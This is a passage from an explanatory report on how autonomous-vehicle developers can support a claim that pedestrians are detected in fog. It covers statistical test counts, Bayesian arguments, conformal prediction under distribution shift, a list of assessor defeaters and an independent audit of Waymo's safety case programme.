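The second condition is harder. If the detector misses everyone who returns fewer than five points, the developer has to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in fog return so few. Showing this by counting would again take 30,000 encounters. A physical argument could take fewer. The developer could place a dummy the size of the smallest pedestrian, in the least reflective clothing, 30 metres away in the densest fog that the claim covers. If it returned at least 20 points in every scan, easier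 cases should return more. The assessor would still have to consider causes that the test left out, such as a dirty lidar window.

The developer could need only a tenth of the 30,000 encounters. Suppose the assessor considers just two possibilities: the causal argument holds and the vehicle misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 in fog, or it fails and the vehicle misses 1 in 1,000. After seeing the causal-feature test, she thinks both equally likely. The developer then records 3,000 fog encounters without a miss. The chance of that is 97% if the argument holds and 5% if it fails, so she can be 95% sure that it holds.

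The reduction in testing depends on ruling out miss rates between the two. If a failed argument meant that the vehicle missed 1 pedestrian in 5,000, a vehicle for which the argument failed would have a 55% chance of completing 3,000 encounters without a miss, and that result would leave the assessor only 64% sure that the argument holds. The developer therefore also needs a reason to believe that a detector that relied on a shortcut would miss pedestrians often enough for a short test to reveal it. That is plausible if fog always destroys the shortcut, but not if the shortcut fails only beside a certain kind of wall.

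### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction also gives a guarantee from a limited number of tests, by turning a model's past errors into a margin around its next estimate. Suppose the developer measures how far off the system's estimate of a pedestrian's position was in 99 encounters. If the 90th smallest error is 0.5 metres, the next error will be at most 0.5 metres with a probability of at least 90%. The planner can then keep the vehicle more than 0.5 metres from the estimated position. The method works with any model, however opaque, but the new encounter has to come from the same distribution as the 99 measured.

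If the developer collected the 99 errors in clear air, the guarantee does not apply in fog. Suppose fog doubles every error. The 0.5-metre margin then covers only errors that would have been up to 0.25 metres in clear air. If those made up 60% of the total, the probability that the margin covers an error falls from 90% to 60%, and the planner gets no warning of the drop from the calculation.

Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, tested this in simulation. A vehicle had to avoid two moving obstacles in a two-lane corridor. In all ten test environments, the obstacles were faster than in the original environment by the same small amount, and their destinations shifted step by step from one test environment to the next. The target was 90%. When the vehicle planned its whole path at the start, using margins from the original environment, it often violated the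 safety limit. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions, even where the margins had become unreliable.

They then used a robust version of the method, which enlarges the margin to allow for a shift of up to size r. It reached the 90% target in all ten environments and almost completely avoided collisions. To keep the margins from becoming too large, the vehicle estimated the current conditions from the obstacles' sideways speed, and a generative model produced artificial errors suited to those conditions.

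The guarantee now depends on r. Rahaman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot know r without prior knowledge of the new conditions. They estimate it from some test data or, if they have none, from data for similar conditions. Four of the five environments left out of the generative model's training lay between ones that were included. In the fog example, the method might work at a visibility of 150 metres if the developer had data from 100 and 200 metres, but the developer would have little basis for choosing r at 50 metres. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) describes a related problem. Networks trained in advance to predict from camera images whether a vehicle will stay safe become unreliable when their inputs change, so Mao and colleagues adapt them during use. They tested this on two simulated tasks and small physical cars.

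Even without a shift, conformal prediction would not greatly reduce the number of encounters the developer needs. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, it needs errors from at least 9,999 past encounters, because with fewer the margin is infinite. This guarantee is an average over all the sets of encounters the developer might have collected, so with exactly 9,999 encounters there is still a 37% chance that the true failure rate is above 1 in 10,000. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 encounters, the same number as before. The method also puts its margin around an estimated position, so it does not protect a pedestrian the system has not detected.

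### Defeaters to raise

For the fog claim, an assessor should raise at least these defeaters:

- The tests took place in lighter fog than the claim covers, or nobody measured the visibility.
- The encounters came from too few days, places or vehicles to count as independent.
- The dummies reflected more laser light than dark coats do, or included no children, wheelchair users or people lying on the road.
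- The developer chose the detector's settings using results from the same fog tests.
- The simulator has not been compared with real fog at the distance in the claim.
- The developer retrained the detector, or changed the lidar's software, after the tests.
- The test vehicles used different lenses, filters or data processing from the production vehicles. Burton and colleagues warn that a model can come to depend on hidden features of the equipment used in training.
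- The causal-feature test altered only the surroundings that the developer had already suspected.
- The vehicle's own detections decided which encounters entered the count, so pedestrians whom it never noticed are missing.
- Fog came together with another condition, such as darkness or a dirty lidar window, that the developer tested only separately.

These are all undercutting defeaters, and the developer can answer most of them with records or a few new tests. The defeater about unnoticed pedestrians is more serious because it affects every count of misses. To answer it, the developer needs an independent record of which pedestrians were present, as it does for monitoring after deployment. A record showing 30 misses in 30,000 encounters would be a rebutting defeater, because that miss rate is ten times the claim's limit.

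### The independent audit of Waymo's safety case programme

Few outsiders have seen how a company handles such questions. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing Waymo's safety case programme and its remote assistance programme, through which staff give vehicles information in unusual situations. For the first, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies on creating claims, identifying evidence and managing the whole process, and interviewed staff to check that they applied the policies. In the SAE method's terms, the policies are procedural support and the interviews are a check on implementation.

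According to Waymo, TÜV SÜD confirmed that the programme satisfied ISO 15026-2, a standard for assurance cases, and followed all the guidance in a best practice from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. The consortium describes the best practice as a way to review whether safety arguments are credible and well supported, identify gaps and evaluate uncertainties (AVSC, 2025). It published the document on 14 October 2025, only weeks before Waymo's announcement.

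The audit is useful evidence that Waymo has a system for building and checking its safety case and that staff use it. However, the announcement does not include TÜV SÜD's report, the claims in the safety case, any grades or any miss rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether Waymo makes a claim about pedestrians in fog or how many encounters support it. Waymo says the audit "verifies over a decade of engineering rigor", which is more than a review of procedures and their use can establish.

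A good process can also overlook a hazard. About five months after the announcement, a Waymo taxi in San Antonio slowed for floodwater and then drove into it. TÜV SÜD may still have been right about the process, because an auditor can confirm that a company reviews its list of hazards without knowing whether the list is complete.

The evidence also has to apply to the place where the vehicle will drive. In October 2025, someone on a mailing list for system safety specialists asked whether Waymo had a public, externally verified safety case. Ladkin (2025), in *Waymo cars coming to London*, replied that he did not know, but he expected separate safety cases for California, Arizona and London. One audit of Waymo's procedures could support all three. For a claim about fog in London, Waymo would still need to know how dense the fog there gets, what share of encounters with pedestrians happens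 in it and how often the vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian.
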